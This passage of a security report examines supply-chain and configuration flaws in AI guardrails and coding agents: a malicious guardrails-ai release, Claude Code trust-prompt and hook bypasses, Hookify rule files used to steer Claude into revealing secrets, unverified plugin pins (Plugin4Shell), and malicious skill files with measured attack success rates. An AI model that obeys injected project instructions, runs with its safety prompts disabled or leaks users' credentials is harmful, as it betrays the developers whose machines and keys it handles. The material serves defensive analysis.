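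The logs are better evidence about the company's own services. An attacker with the company's deployment secrets might have tried to take customer data from those services, and the maintainers found no sign of that. If a running copy of 0.10.1 normally contacts the company, the absence of requests from that version could also mean that few people ran it. Even then, a copy on a machine that blocked such traffic would not have appeared in the logs.

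Users could learn more from their own network records, which might show a connection to the attacker's server. Public figures don't show how many users were affected. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the security company OX Security found at least 400 GitHub repositories with credentials stolen in the wider campaign, but it doesn't break the number down by package. Snyk lists 6,998 GitHub stars for guardrails-ai, but stars measure how many people have bookmarked the project, not how many installed the bad version.

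It isn't certain that the second program stole anything during those two hours, because SafeDep couldn't recover it. JFrog studied a similar malicious release of Mistral AI's Python library, which downloaded its second program from another address. At first that address returned only a line of text from TeamPCP, but later it supplied a program that stole credentials.

If the attackers did the same with guardrails-ai, the first people to import 0.10.1 may have lost nothing. But the malicious code retried the download each time an application imported the library, so someone who still had 0.10.1 installed after the quarantine could have received a more harmful program later if the server was still reachable.

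OSV's *Malicious code in guardrails-ai (PyPI)* (2026), an entry based on Google's research, lists credential theft, spreading to other packages and attempts to stay on the machine. Some of this may describe the wider campaign rather than this release. Without the second program, nobody can say exactly what happened on a given user's machine, so the maintainers were right to tell users to assume the worst.

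The order of cleanup steps may also matter. The campaign's JavaScript malware could install a monitor that deleted the user's home folder if someone cancelled a stolen GitHub token. JFrog therefore recommends isolating the machine and removing the malware before cancelling any tokens. The Python malware worked differently, according to Wiz's analysis in The Hacker News, so guardrails-ai users may not have faced this danger. Disconnecting the machine first is still an easy precaution, but the maintainers' short advisory doesn't include it.

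### An attack on credentials

Nothing public suggests that the attacker wanted to weaken the checks in guardrails-ai. SafeDep compared 0.10.1 with 0.10.0 and found no changes except the 15 added lines, and Gurucul found the same. The code that ran the checks was therefore identical in both versions, so an application using the malicious version could have kept blocking the same answers as before.

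In the guardrails-ai attack, the second program ran with the application's privileges, so it might have interfered with the checks after it started. But the program JFrog recovered from the Mistral AI attack was built mainly to steal cloud keys, private keys, the contents of password managers and the settings of AI coding tools.

The choice of targets also suggests that the attackers wanted credentials. That night they published malicious versions of more than 170 npm packages, including tools for building websites, automating office work and handling aviation data. They probably picked guardrails-ai because a stolen token let them publish it and many of the applications that used it had valuable keys, rather than because it was a guardrail.

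The attackers did exploit AI agents in another part of the campaign. The JavaScript malware could add hooks to Claude Code that ran the malware again whenever the developer started Claude Code. SafeDep found that the malware could also add these hooks to a project's repository, which would spread them to other developers who downloaded the project.

Removing guardrails-ai, unlike removing most other libraries, could leave an application without safety checks. A company that deleted 0.10.1 and couldn't get 0.10.0 from PyPI had to fetch the library from GitHub, stop its application, or run it without the checks. A company could avoid this choice by keeping its own copy of the last version it trusted.

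### Flaws in the guard's own code

An earlier flaw in guardrails-ai, CVE-2024-45858, was dangerous even in releases that nobody had tampered with. Developers could store the library's rules in a file, and HiddenLayer's *Eval on XML parameters allows arbitrary code execution when loading RAIL file* (2024) reports that the library executed some of the settings in that file as Python code. A developer who loaded a rule file recommended on a forum could have run a stranger's code without knowing it.

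Leo Ring, a research intern at the security company HiddenLayer, found the flaw. HiddenLayer first contacted the project on 8 July 2024. The maintainers released a fix in version 0.5.10 on 17 September, and HiddenLayer published its findings the next day.

HiddenLayer lists versions 0.2.9 to 0.5.0 as affected, but Ecosyste.ms' *Guardrails has an arbitrary code execution vulnerability* reproduces a description from GitHub's database that extends the range up to 0.5.10. It is safest to assume that the versions in between also have the flaw, since the fix only arrived in 0.5.10.

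Checking the release's hash wouldn't have caught a malicious rule file, because the library itself would have been genuine. Rule files need the same caution as programs if the guard can execute their contents.

GitLab's *CVE-2026-31233* (2026) describes a similar weakness in the library's installer for validators. In versions up to 0.6.7, the installer ran a script named in data from Guardrails Hub without properly checking it, so anyone able to publish a malicious package there could run code on the machines of people who installed it. GitLab published the entry on 12 May, just after the malicious release, but the two problems are separate.

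In June, GitLab still listed no solution for this flaw, even though the maintainers had released several versions after 0.6.7 and the entry doesn't list them as affected. Users can't tell from the entry whether upgrading removes the flaw or whether nobody has checked the newer versions.

The checks built into an agent harness can also have flaws. HiddenLayer lists two from September 2026 in Mistral Vibe, Mistral AI's coding agent, which decides which commands need the user's approval. Vibe automatically approved a large set of commands without limiting them to the project's folder, so they could reach files anywhere on the machine. Its approval check also ignored environment variables set as part of a command, which an attacker could use to make an approved program run other code without the user being asked.

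## Claude Code hooks and Hookify: who may write a guard's rules

The rule-file flaw in guardrails-ai could hurt only developers who chose to load a stranger's file. A coding agent's guard may automatically load rules from the project folder. Developers often download strangers' projects to try a library or fix a bug, so a stranger may have written some of the guard's rules.

Keeping rules in the project gives everyone who works on it the same checks and lets teams add rules that make sense only for that project. But anyone who can change the project can also change those rules. In 2025 and 2026, researchers repeatedly found that Claude Code acted on a project's settings before the user had agreed, or after the user had agreed without knowing what would happen.

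### Hooks that came with the project

When a developer first starts Claude Code in an unfamiliar folder, it displays a prompt asking whether they trust the files there. In *Caught in the Hook*, Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026), of the security company Check Point, tested how well this trust prompt protected users.

The researchers added a hook to a project's settings file that opened the calculator whenever a session started. According to the prompt to accept the folder, Claude Code might execute files "with your permission", so they expected a second prompt, like the one that appears before an ordinary shell command. Instead, the calculator opened as soon as they accepted the folder. An attacker could have used a hook to start malware.

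Check Point reported this on 21 July 2025, and Anthropic finished its fix, a clearer warning, on 26 August. According to GitLab's *GHSA-ph6w-f82w-28w6* (2025), the old prompt didn't properly explain that accepting a folder let Claude Code execute the files in it without asking again. Hooks in an accepted project still run without a separate review.

Check Point's next finding, CVE-2025-59536, concerned the tool servers that a project can list for Claude Code to start. The new warning covered these too, but a project could approve its own servers in advance through its settings. When the researchers tried this, the calculator opened on top of the trust prompt before they answered it. Anthropic changed Claude Code so that no tool server starts until the user accepts the folder.

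The researchers also found that a project could redirect Claude Code's traffic to an attacker's server. Claude Code sent its first requests before the user answered the prompt, and each contained the user's Anthropic access key. An attacker could have used that key to read files that the user's colleagues had stored in a shared workspace. Claude Code now makes no network requests until the user has answered.

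### Code that ran before the answer

Claude Code's preparation before displaying the prompt gave projects other ways to run code. For example, it checked the installed version of Yarn, a JavaScript package manager. CIRCL's *GHSA-2JJV-QF24-VFM4* (2025) explains that newer versions of Yarn load plugins from the project even for this check, so a malicious plugin could run before the user had accepted anything. Anthropic fixed this several versions before it fixed the Check Point flaws, but the advisory appeared nearly four weeks after the one about hooks.

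Claude Code also ran Git, the program that tracks changes to a project, and a project can configure Git to start other programs. Nizry's *Arbitrary code execution and Claude Code CLI* describes how Anthropic removed one early use of Git, and Nizry then found another that was still exploitable. Some project hooks could also run before the answer. Anthropic had fixed these problems by 16 December 2025, in version 2.0.71. Microsoft's Visual Studio Code and the JetBrains editors had a very similar Git flaw earlier.

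In March 2026, OSV's *GHSA-mmgp-wc2j-qcv7* (2026) described how a project's settings could stop the trust prompt from appearing. A month later, GitLab's *CVE-2026-40068* (2026) described how a malicious project could also bypass the prompt by posing as a folder the user had already trusted, and then run its hooks. The attacker had to know or guess that folder's location.

The table below gives versions and publication dates for five of these flaws. The version for the tool servers comes from GitLab's *CVE-2025-59536* (2025), and the versions in the last two rows come from Adversa AI's *TrustFall* (2026).

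| Advisory | What went wrong | First safe version | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-59828 | Yarn plugins ran before the answer | 1.0.39 | 24 September 2025 |
| GHSA-ph6w-f82w-28w6 | The warning didn't explain that project files could run without further confirmation | 1.0.87 | 29 August 2025 |
| CVE-2025-59536 | Tool servers started before the answer | 1.0.111 | 3 October 2025 |
| CVE-2026-21852 | Claude Code sent the access key before the answer | 2.0.65 | 21 January 2026 |
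| CVE-2026-33068 | A project could suppress the prompt | 2.1.53 | 19 March 2026 |

Adversa AI, a security company, complains that Anthropic fixed each setting separately without reviewing the general practice of accepting powerful settings from a project. The complaint seems fair, though the list is also long because several teams were looking for this kind of flaw.

Criminals have also used hooks, including in the guardrails-ai campaign. Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026) cites three malicious JavaScript packages that added hooks to Claude Code. Tenable describes a worm that searched the user's home folder for the settings of AI coding tools and added a hook to each one it found. The trust prompt is little help against that worm because the hook is in the user's own settings rather than in a project they could refuse to trust.

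### Hookify's rule files

Hookify is a plugin in Anthropic's official marketplace that lets users write their own guard rules without programming. skills.sh's *Writing Hookify Rules* explains that each rule is a text file in the project's settings folder that contains a pattern and a message. When a command or edit matches the pattern, Hookify shows the message as a warning or blocks the action. A new rule takes effect on the next tool call, and the user can remove it by deleting the file.

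Pluto Security, a company that researches AI tools, found that Hookify also loaded rule files that came with a downloaded project. Hookify passed their text to the model as a system message, which the model treats as more trustworthy than a file it reads. An attacker could therefore put a rule file in a project, written in ordinary sentences with no code, and steer the agent of anyone who had Hookify installed and accepted the folder.

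Pluto tested this on Claude Opus 4.6 with five pieces of text, each written to look like an innocent project convention but meant to make the model reveal secrets, such as the access keys in its environment variables. The model followed all five and didn't flag any of them as an attack.

Five successes out of five are enough to show a real problem, but the test was small and used only one model. Pluto reports no comparison with the same text in an ordinary instructions file, which Claude Code also loads from a trusted project, so the result doesn't show how much the trusted channel contributed. Pluto describes an experiment rather than an attack on real users, and it's unclear whether any of the secrets left the test machine.

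### What accepting a folder means

Anthropic closed Pluto's report, saying the behavior was as designed. It regards the trust prompt as the security boundary, so once the user accepts the folder, the project's instructions, hooks and plugin rules are "intentionally loaded".

This view is at least consistent. Anthropic fixed the flaws that let a project act before the user had said whether to trust it, because those broke the boundary. On this view, the user has agreed to what happens after that. Developers who trust a project also tend to build it and run its tests, which already lets its author run code on their machines. An extra question about rule files wouldn't stop an attacker who had put malware in the tests.

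Pluto objects that Anthropic's approach leaves the user as "the structural defense". The user has to notice that a harmless-looking convention is an attempt to get at their passwords. Pluto later reported four more trust gaps in Claude Code's function hooks, a newer type of hook that runs inside Claude Code. One gap was that users weren't told what such a hook could do.

Adversa AI accepts that Anthropic may decide where the boundary is, but argues that users don't know what they are agreeing to. Before version 2.1, the prompt warned that a project's tool servers could run code, and users could accept the folder without enabling those servers. In version 2.1.129, which Adversa AI tested, the prompt only asked "Is this a project you created or one you trust?" and said that Claude Code could execute files "here", although a tool server can reach any file that the user can.

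The wording matters because Anthropic fixed the hooks flaw by making the warning clearer. The new prompt still mentions executing files, but it is vaguer, which partly undoes that fix.

Google's Gemini CLI lists a project's tool servers by name in its trust prompt. Cursor's command-line agent warns about them without listing them, and GitHub's Copilot CLI asks a general question like Claude Code's. All four preselect the answer that trusts the folder. In automated builds, Claude Code doesn't show a prompt, so nobody can refuse.

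Anthropic's view means a lot of work for careful users, who have to inspect a folder's hidden settings before accepting it and remember which of their plugins will read files there. Writing for Red Hat, Kapner advises reviewing instruction files as if they were programs with full permissions, since automated scanners can't recognise malicious prose. Datadog Security Labs doubts that any manual review can prove a project safe, and recommends opening unfamiliar projects in a disposable environment without valuable credentials. That is more realistic than reading every file, but few people will do it each time they want to try a library.

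The critics' approach has drawbacks too. Users would have to understand and answer more questions, and a list of tool servers doesn't help much if the attacker has given a malicious server an unremarkable name.

The critics are more convincing in the Hookify case because Hookify is a guard, and people install guards partly in case something in a project misleads the agent. If the guard loads its rules from that same project, it offers the least protection when the project is hostile. Anthropic could have fixed this without adding another prompt, for example by having Hookify load only rules that the user had created on that machine.

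### A museum's photo rule

A harmless example helps to compare other ways of controlling a guard's rules. Suppose a museum wants the agent that maintains its website to ask before deleting anything from the photos folder. A volunteer then sends in a new version of the project whose rule file:

- lets the agent delete photos more than ten years old without asking
- makes the agent ask before it changes the opening hours
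- tells the agent to write every caption in capital letters

The museum would want the question about opening hours, but not the exemption for old photos. The caption instruction tests whether someone who can edit the rules can also steer the agent in other ways, and isn't a safety check.

### Rules set only by an administrator

A company can set rules for Claude Code that users and projects can't override. Anthropic's *Deploy managed settings* describes several ways to do this, including a file in a protected system folder and a central web console. Hooks from users and projects normally run alongside the administrator's hooks but can't remove them. A stricter setting blocks all other hooks except those in plugins the administrator has required.

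If the museum let only its administrator write rules, the volunteer's changes would have no effect. The old photos would stay protected and the captions readable, but the useful question about opening hours would be missing until the administrator added it. A small museum may not have an administrator, but Adversa AI points out that a developer working alone can put a managed settings file on their own machine, where it will apply to every project they open.

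These rules are secure only if ordinary users can't write to the place that stores them. Daniel Vaughan (2026) describes a Windows flaw, CVE-2026-35603, in which Claude Code loaded its managed settings from a location where any user of the machine could create them. Claude Code no longer reads settings from there.

A rule set by an administrator may also never take effect. If a company delivers settings through both the web console and a file, Claude Code by default uses the console's settings and ignores most of the file without warning, so a photo rule in the file would do nothing. Administrators can check which source is active or tell Claude Code to combine them. Cloud sessions that Anthropic hosts don't read settings files on the user's device.

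When an administrator adds a hook through the console, it doesn't run in an interactive session until the developer approves it. This is a sensible precaution, since the hook will run commands on the developer's machine, but it means a new rule may not protect everyone immediately.

Blocking project hooks doesn't control which files an approved guard reads. An administrator who requires a plugin such as Hookify still needs to find out where it gets its rules.

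### Rules that a project can only add

Anthropic's security-guidance plugin lets projects add checks but not remove the built-in ones. For example, a team might add a rule that customer numbers must not appear in routine logs. Anthropic writes that if a project's rule tells the plugin to ignore a whole type of vulnerability, the plugin will still report it.

This approach would suit the museum quite well. The agent would start asking about the opening hours without waiting for an administrator, and the exemption for old photos would have no effect. But the photo rule would have to be built into the guard or stored outside the project, because the volunteer could delete it from the project's rule file.

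The caption instruction might still work. The rule files in Pluto's experiment didn't need to remove any checks, because the harm came from the text they added. A guard could avoid this by letting a project supply only a pattern and a choice between asking and blocking, and using a standard message written by the guard's developer. The agent would then get a less helpful explanation of why it was stopped.

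Ordinary code also makes it easier to guarantee that a project's additions don't override the built-in checks. The security-guidance plugin's quick check can always run its own patterns first. In the plugin's deeper reviews, a language model reads the project's guidance together with the built-in checklist and may not weigh the two as intended. Anthropic describes the added rules as guidance and warns that the reviewer can miss problems.

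Even a rule that only adds a check can cause trouble if it matches too much. In security-guidance, such a rule would produce many pointless warnings, but it couldn't block the agent because the plugin never blocks anything. The plugin also limits users and projects to 50 custom patterns and 8 kilobytes of guidance, and it skips patterns that look likely to take too long to match. A guard that blocks actions would need to be stricter, since one bad addition could stop the agent from working.

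### Asking again after a change

A project that was safe when the user accepted it may later become unsafe. In February 2026, the security company Mindgard told Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that their coding agents continued to trust a folder after someone had changed its settings. According to Mindgard's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever*, all three companies closed the reports without treating the behaviour as a vulnerability. Anthropic expected users to catch bad changes through code review. OpenAI raised the problem of approval fatigue, in which people see so many prompts that they stop reading them.

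Mindgard replies that a project's hooks and tool servers rarely change after setup, so users would seldom see a prompt. A reviewer can easily miss one changed word in an update to forty files. People who join the project later can also change its settings, although the user never decided to trust them.

Mindgard proposes that the agent record a hash of the settings and of every file they refer to. If a hash changes, the agent would show the user what changed and who changed it, then wait for approval. Other products already do something similar. Cursor fixed a comparable flaw in 2025 within 13 days of learning about it, and Visual Studio Code asks the user for approval again when a tool server's configuration changes.

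According to Datadog Security Labs, OpenAI's Codex has hashed the definition of each hook that runs a command since version 0.129.0, and it skips a new or changed hook until the user has reviewed it. Hooks from an administrator are exempt. In Datadog's tests, though, Codex still started a trusted project's tool servers without a second review.

If the museum's guard asked for approval again after each change, the user would see all the volunteer's edits before they took effect. An attentive user would probably reject the exemption and the capital letters, but a user in a hurry might accept everything. The user could keep the question about opening hours while rejecting the rest only if the guard let them approve each change separately.

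The volunteer's edits might also not trigger a prompt. Codex checks a hook's definition but not the scripts the hook runs, so if the photo check were in a separate script, the volunteer could change that script without a new review. Mindgard's version would catch this because it covers the files the settings refer to. Neither version helps if the project was already malicious when the user first accepted it.

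Mindgard's argument that prompts would be rare is also weaker for Hookify than for hooks and tool servers. Hookify's instructions encourage users to adjust a rule and test it straight away, so its rule files may change several times in an afternoon. The guard could skip the prompt when users edit their own rules, but it would need to reliably distinguish those edits from the agent's.

The museum would do best to combine these approaches. The administrator could set the photo rule, and the project could add rules that only ask or block. The user would then need to approve only new text that the model will read or new code that the guard will run. These approval prompts should be rare enough that people still read them.

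## Plugin4Shell: plugin versions that were pinned but not verified

A hash can reveal changes to a plugin as well as to a project's settings. A marketplace can record the hash of a snapshot that someone has reviewed, so that users get that snapshot. This works only if the harness checks the plugin it receives against the hash. On 17 September 2026, AIR Security's *Plugin4Shell* disclosed that four popular coding agents did not make this check. AIR is a young company that sells tools for vetting agent add-ons.

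### How a pin should work

Suppose the museum wants to install a guardrail plugin called PhotoGuard. Real commit hashes have 40 characters, but four are enough for an example.

1. A reviewer reads one snapshot of PhotoGuard and finds nothing wrong with it. Its hash is 7c1e.
2. The marketplace records 7c1e in PhotoGuard's catalogue entry. This record is the pin.
3. The museum's harness reads the entry and asks PhotoGuard's repository for snapshot 7c1e.
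4. When the files arrive, the harness works out for itself which snapshot they are.
5. It compares that snapshot's hash with the pin.
6. If both are 7c1e, the harness installs the plugin. If the files turn out to be snapshot b402, it refuses to install them and reports an error.

The last three steps are needed even though the harness has already requested the right snapshot. PhotoGuard's developer controls the repository, and might be dishonest or have lost the account to an attacker. The museum therefore needs a check that doesn't rely on the repository, and its own harness can do the comparison.

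The hash also has to be long. Four characters allow only 65,536 hashes, so an attacker could easily produce a malicious snapshot with the same hash as the good one. Forty characters allow about 10^48. According to GitHub's documentation, Copilot accepts only the full 40 characters in a pin. Unlike the tags in the Trivy attack, a hash can't be moved to another snapshot.

### What AIR found

Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI all requested the pinned commit but did not check that it was the one they installed. In the museum's case, the harness would have gone straight from step 3 to installing the files. An attacker could therefore have replaced PhotoGuard with other code while the pin still appeared to work.

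The attacker first needed control of the plugin's repository. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) lists three ways to get it: the author turns malicious, someone steals a maintainer's account, or the repository gets a new owner. The attack could work even if the marketplace was honest and its reviewers were careful. This is why AIR warned companies reviewing and pinning their plugins that "doing the right thing does not protect you".

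AIR calls the flaw "zero-click", meaning the victim doesn't have to do anything. *Plugin4Shell* (Sakis, 2026) adds that this applies when automatic updates are on. Copilot's command-line version updates plugins from its built-in marketplace at the start of each session in a trusted folder, according to GitHub's documentation. Users have to turn on automatic updates for marketplaces they have added themselves. Some Copilot users would therefore have had to install or update the plugin before the flaw could affect them.

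AIR's headline figure of "millions of agents" affected is best read as the number that had the flaw. An attacker could reach only those that used a plugin from a repository the attacker controlled, which would usually be far fewer.

Constantin (2026) explains in *Plugin4Shell* that the fix was one added line, which makes the agent check that the snapshot it has matches the pin and stop if it doesn't.

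### Which agents have a fix

AIR found the flaw in May 2026 and told all four vendors in June. The table shows each agent's status when AIR published its findings, and the latest public information.

| Agent | On 17 September 2026 | Latest information |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Fixed in version 2.1.179, released on 16 June | Many newer versions are available |
| Codex | Fixed in version 0.146.0 | Version 0.170.0 came out by 18 November |
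| GitHub Copilot | No fix | Digital Matters found no sign of a fix on 27 September |
| Gemini CLI | No fix planned | Google is retiring it |

The Codex version in the last column comes from Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026). Anyone who has updated Claude Code or Codex since the summer should have the fix.

Anthropic acted quickly but did not tell its users about the fix. According to Digital Matters, the release notes for version 2.1.179 list nine changes, and none of them mentions the pin check. A company that relies on release notes to decide which updates are urgent would have had no reason to install this one quickly. OpenAI was more open and included the entry "Verify Git plugin SHA checkouts" in the Codex changelog. That entry is also the best evidence from outside AIR that the flaw was real.

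Companies also could not rely on their vulnerability scanners, which mostly look for flaws with a public identifier. The Hacker News reported on 18 September that Plugin4Shell had no identifier and that none of the four vendors had published an advisory. Digital Matters later looked for an identifier and vendor advisories but found none.

Anthropic fixed the flaw without mentioning it, and GitHub may have done the same, so a missing changelog entry doesn't prove that Copilot is still vulnerable. But Copilot users have no good reason to assume a fix. Digital Matters advises them to control who can add plugin sources and to know which repositories their pins refer to. GitHub lets an organisation lock its marketplaces centrally so employees can't redirect them. This keeps out unfamiliar repositories but doesn't help if someone hijacks one the organisation has already approved.

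Google confirmed on 4 August that it wouldn't patch Gemini CLI. It had moved consumer users to a replacement, Antigravity CLI, in June. People who still run Gemini CLI remain exposed to the flaw, and pinning a plugin gives them little protection if its repository is hijacked.

### The hijacked skills

AIR presents Plugin4Shell as the third part of a series about skills. A skill is a folder of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent uses to do a particular task. Plugins often contain skills. In the first part, AIR built a malicious skill, watched it spread and, by its own account, took control of more than 26,000 agents.

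The second part, which AIR calls SkillJacking, concerned skills that people were already using. AIR reports that 925 of them "were hijacked out from under their maintainers" through the repositories behind them, affecting 134,000 agents. An attacker would need repositories like these to exploit Plugin4Shell.

AIR doesn't explain how it counted where it gives these figures. The 134,000 agents could be installations, downloads or separate computers, and PyPI's LiteLLM figures showed that download counts can differ greatly from the number of victims. The average is about 145 agents per skill, but a few popular skills may account for most of the total. It's also unclear whether criminals had taken over the 925 repositories or AIR's researchers had shown that a takeover was possible.

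The numbers are therefore weak evidence of how much harm anyone suffered, but better evidence that maintainers can lose control of their repositories. That would be worrying even if the true figure were a tenth of AIR's.

AIR has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells two related products, Air Marketplace and Air Filter. It writes that companies using them "were not affected by Plugin4Shell", but also that a marketplace "cannot fully close this" because the missing check belongs in the agent. Both statements can be true if Air Filter provided part of the protection, but customers would want to know which product protected them and how.

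### Was it the first?

AIR's description of Plugin4Shell as "the first supply chain vulnerability of the AI agent ecosystem" is hard to accept in any broad sense, because attackers had already moved from Trivy to LiteLLM in March 2026, six months before AIR published.

VPNCentral's *Aqua Trivy Extension Hit by AI-Powered Supply Chain Attack* describes two malicious versions of Trivy's editor extension, published on 27 and 28 February, that took over Claude, Codex, Gemini and other coding tools on the developer's machine. According to Pillar Security, the extension started these agents with their safety prompts turned off and instructed them to collect private keys and other credentials.

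AIR could fairly reply that these attacks used stolen passwords and tokens, whereas Plugin4Shell is a flaw in a product. A stolen token is not a fault in LiteLLM's design, but the missing check was a mistake in four agents' own code.

Even on this narrower reading, the claim is doubtful, because the flaw GitLab had published in May in the guardrails-ai installer is surely a supply-chain vulnerability in AI software. AIR might exclude it because guardrails-ai isn't a plugin for coding agents. The claim would then be much narrower, that AIR was the first to publish a flaw in how coding agents verify pinned plugins, which may well be true.

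The faulty code was in the agents, so only their vendors could fix it. AIR nonetheless argues that Plugin4Shell attacks the marketplaces underneath, whereas earlier research targeted the model or the agent.

### Can plugins be pinned to a hash at all?

A month before AIR's disclosure, Red Hat published Kapner's guide to securing Claude Code plugins, which says that updates have "no version pinning, no content hash". The claim about pinning is inconsistent with Plugin4Shell, which got around version pins.

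The vendors' documentation shows that the guide's claim is too strong. Anthropic's version field is a form of version pinning, but a weak one, because it can contain any text and nothing ties that text to particular files. An attacker who took over the author's account could change both the text and the files.

GitHub documents that a Copilot marketplace entry can pin a plugin to the full hash of a commit, and recommends this for "reproducible installs". At least one marketplace requires a 40-character hash. A code change mirrored on git.cynarski.dev adds this requirement to the submission check for GitHub's awesome-copilot marketplace.

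Anthropic confirmed to AIR in June that it had repaired Claude Code's check on pinned commits, so Claude Code must have supported such pins two months before Red Hat's guide appeared.

Red Hat's description does fit a marketplace entry without a pin. Kapner explains that someone who reinstalls such a plugin gets whatever its main branch contains at the time, including a malicious change made five minutes earlier. The hash is optional in GitHub's format, and the marketplace owner decides whether to include it. A user who installs a plugin by name may never find out whether its entry has one.

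Kapner advises plugin developers to publish each release under a protected tag and direct users to that tag. This is better than following the main branch, but where the marketplace accepts a hash, one that the harness verifies is better still.

### A bad version that passed review

A verified pin guarantees that the museum gets the snapshot the reviewer read. If the reviewer missed malicious files in that snapshot, every user gets them, and the comparison still succeeds.

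Skills are especially hard to review because the harmful part may be ordinary English. Kapner notes that a thorough 200-line skill still reads like a good one even if three of its lines send out the user's data. AIR's first experiment suggests that such a skill can also become popular.

The agent is unlikely to catch what the reviewer missed. *Malicious Skill Files and the Agent Plugins Supply Chain*, on Daniel Vaughan's blog, summarises an August 2026 study in which Yang and colleagues created 2,826 malicious skill files with harmful commands disguised as routine setup. The attacks succeeded in about 96 percent of runs on Gemini CLI and about 73 percent on Qwen Code. The agents explicitly recognised the danger in only 2 percent of runs. The study covered only these two agents, so the rates may be quite different for Claude Code or Codex.

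When someone discovers that snapshot 7c1e is malicious, the marketplace has to change or remove the pin. Until then, even a pin that works correctly keeps installing the malware and blocks security fixes.

### Code that arrives later

A plugin often needs other software, which the plugin's hash doesn't necessarily cover. For example, PhotoGuard might contain an instruction to download the newest version of an image library. Pinning PhotoGuard to snapshot 7c1e keeps that instruction the same, but the library it downloads could be different every week.

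Plugins can also depend on other plugins. Anthropic lets a developer list these dependencies by name, with or without a version, and Claude Code has to enable them for the plugin that lists them to work. The museum's reviewer would have to read the dependencies too, and each would need its own pin.

Kapner recommends that developers commit a lockfile, a list of the exact versions of everything the plugin needs. The lockfile is part of the snapshot, so changing it changes the plugin's hash. If the lockfile also includes a hash for each library and the installer verifies those hashes, the libraries are protected too. If the installer only requests the listed versions without checking what arrives, the libraries are pinned but not verified, as the plugins were in Plugin4Shell.

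### Servers that change without a commit

Some plugins connect the agent to a tool server on the internet. The plugin contains only the server's address, so the pin covers the address but not the server's behavior. Kapner points out that changing a server's answers "requires no commit, passes no review" and triggers none of the repository's automatic tests.

For example, PhotoGuard could query a remote server to check whether a photo is safe to delete. The server might return sensible answers on the day of the review but approve every deletion a month later. The museum would still have snapshot 7c1e, so repeating the comparison would reveal nothing wrong.

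Anthropic's tool for checking plugins warns developers about server addresses that don't use encryption. This helps against someone who intercepts the connection, as GuptiMiner's makers did with eScan's updates, but not against changes made by the server's owner. The museum would be safer with a plugin that runs its checks locally from the pinned files. If a guard needs an online service, the harness could let a local rule block an action even when the service approves it.

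### Files that change after installation

The comparison in step 5 happens when the harness installs the plugin. After that, another program or the plugin itself could alter the files on disk. Vaughan's article cites SkillHarm, a June 2026 study by Ning and colleagues, in which attacks using skills that rewrote themselves after installation succeeded 69.3 percent of the time. According to the article, Codex 0.147.0 didn't recheck skill files between sessions.

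A proposal called Seal, published on samy-blog.pages.dev, would address this. The user reviews a plugin once, and Seal records a hash of every file in it. Before the agent loads the plugin again, Seal recalculates the hashes and flags or blocks the plugin if anyone has added, removed or changed a file. The record is a file in the project, so colleagues can share it and see changes to it.

The idea is sound and takes little effort, but a plugin hook runs with the user's full permissions, so it could change the record along with its own files. The harness would do better to keep a copy of the record where plugins can't write.

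### What signatures and build records add

A hash identifies one snapshot, but not its author. It also can't verify a newer version, so each time the museum wants to update, someone has to review the new version and record its hash. If the developer signs every release, the harness can check that version 2.2 was signed with the same key as version 2.1, even though the files differ.

The usual difficulty with signing is keeping the key secret for years. Sigstore, an open-source project that began at Red Hat, avoids long-lived keys by tying each signature to an identity through a short-lived certificate. It also records each signature in a public log, which developers can watch for releases that someone else signed in their name. Red Hat has a commercial interest in the approach because it sells a version for companies to run themselves, but the approach has clear advantages over keeping a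 key on a build server.

Build provenance is a record of how a release was made, including which source code and build system produced it. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a framework for such records. For PhotoGuard, the record might state that the project's own build system made the package from snapshot 7c1e. The record matters when users download a finished package, because the package may contain code that was never in the repository.

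The attackers in the March LiteLLM case uploaded their versions straight to PyPI. If LiteLLM had normally published provenance, and users' installers had required it, those versions would have stood out immediately. Provenance would not have helped in October, when LiteLLM's own release system built and signed the malicious version, or with the TanStack packages, whose build records were valid.

PyPI and npm support provenance records backed by Sigstore, so plugins published there can use them without much extra work. A plugin that the harness copies from a repository doesn't automatically come with such a record. The harness also has to reject plugins that fail the check. eScan's updater installed a file even though its signature was apparently invalid. A vendor that forgot to compare two hashes could easily make the same mistake with signatures.

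### Agent Plugins 1.0

On 6 August 2026, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Vercel and Anysphere, the maker of Cursor, published Agent Plugins 1.0, a common plugin format. Anthropic and Google were not among the publishers. A developer can package a plugin once and use it in any harness that supports the format. A week later, GitHub (2026) announced full support in Visual Studio Code and several versions of Copilot.

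The format makes plugins easier to share, but it adds little security. GitHub's documentation lists ten fields for the description file, including the plugin's name, author and licence. The version is optional, and there is no field for a hash or signature. If a developer adds one at the top level, Copilot reports it as unknown and ignores it. Skill files also have no signing, hash pinning or provenance, according to Vaughan's article.

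The missing signature matters more than the missing hash. A hash in the plugin's own description file gives little protection, because anyone who replaced the plugin could replace the hash too. The marketplace's catalogue, where GitHub puts the hash, is a better place for it. A signature could ship with the plugin, because an attacker who changed the files couldn't produce a new valid signature without the developer's signing identity.

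The format does help reviewers a little. Skills and tool servers have fixed locations, and the description file can't redirect Copilot to others. Copilot also rejects a plugin that uses an unsupported version of the format, which is safer than guessing how to read it.

The common format does not include hooks, so a developer who wants a guardrail plugin to block tool calls in several harnesses still has to write separate hooks for each. A reviewer who approves the shared part has not yet read the code that blocks those calls.

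## Cursor and Claude Code: stale plugin caches and guards that do not run

In 2026, users of Cursor and Claude Code found plugins stuck on old versions that nobody had deliberately pinned, and guards that were installed but never checked anything. These were reliability bugs, and no public account connects them to an attack. They still affect security because users may not receive a repaired guard, or may keep using one that has been withdrawn.

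### Four copies of one plugin

Suppose PhotoGuard 2.1, the museum's guardrail plugin, overlooks one way of deleting a photo, and its developer fixes this in version 2.2. The fix has to reach four copies of the plugin in turn:

1. The source repository, where the developer publishes 2.2.
2. The museum's local copy of the marketplace, which lists the available plugins and stays the same until the harness refreshes it.
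3. The installed cache, which changes only when the harness notices a new version and installs it.
4. The version loaded in the running session, which may have started before the update.

Cursor reviews every update to its official marketplace by hand, so the version of a plugin there may be older than the one on GitHub. The user's installed copy can in turn be older than the marketplace version. Cursor checks for updates when it starts and whenever the user returns to its window, according to an employee in the Cursor forum thread *Plugin Update & Version Management*.

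If PhotoGuard's developer fixes the code but leaves the version number at 2.1, Claude Code skips the update and displays "already at the latest version", as Anthropic documents.

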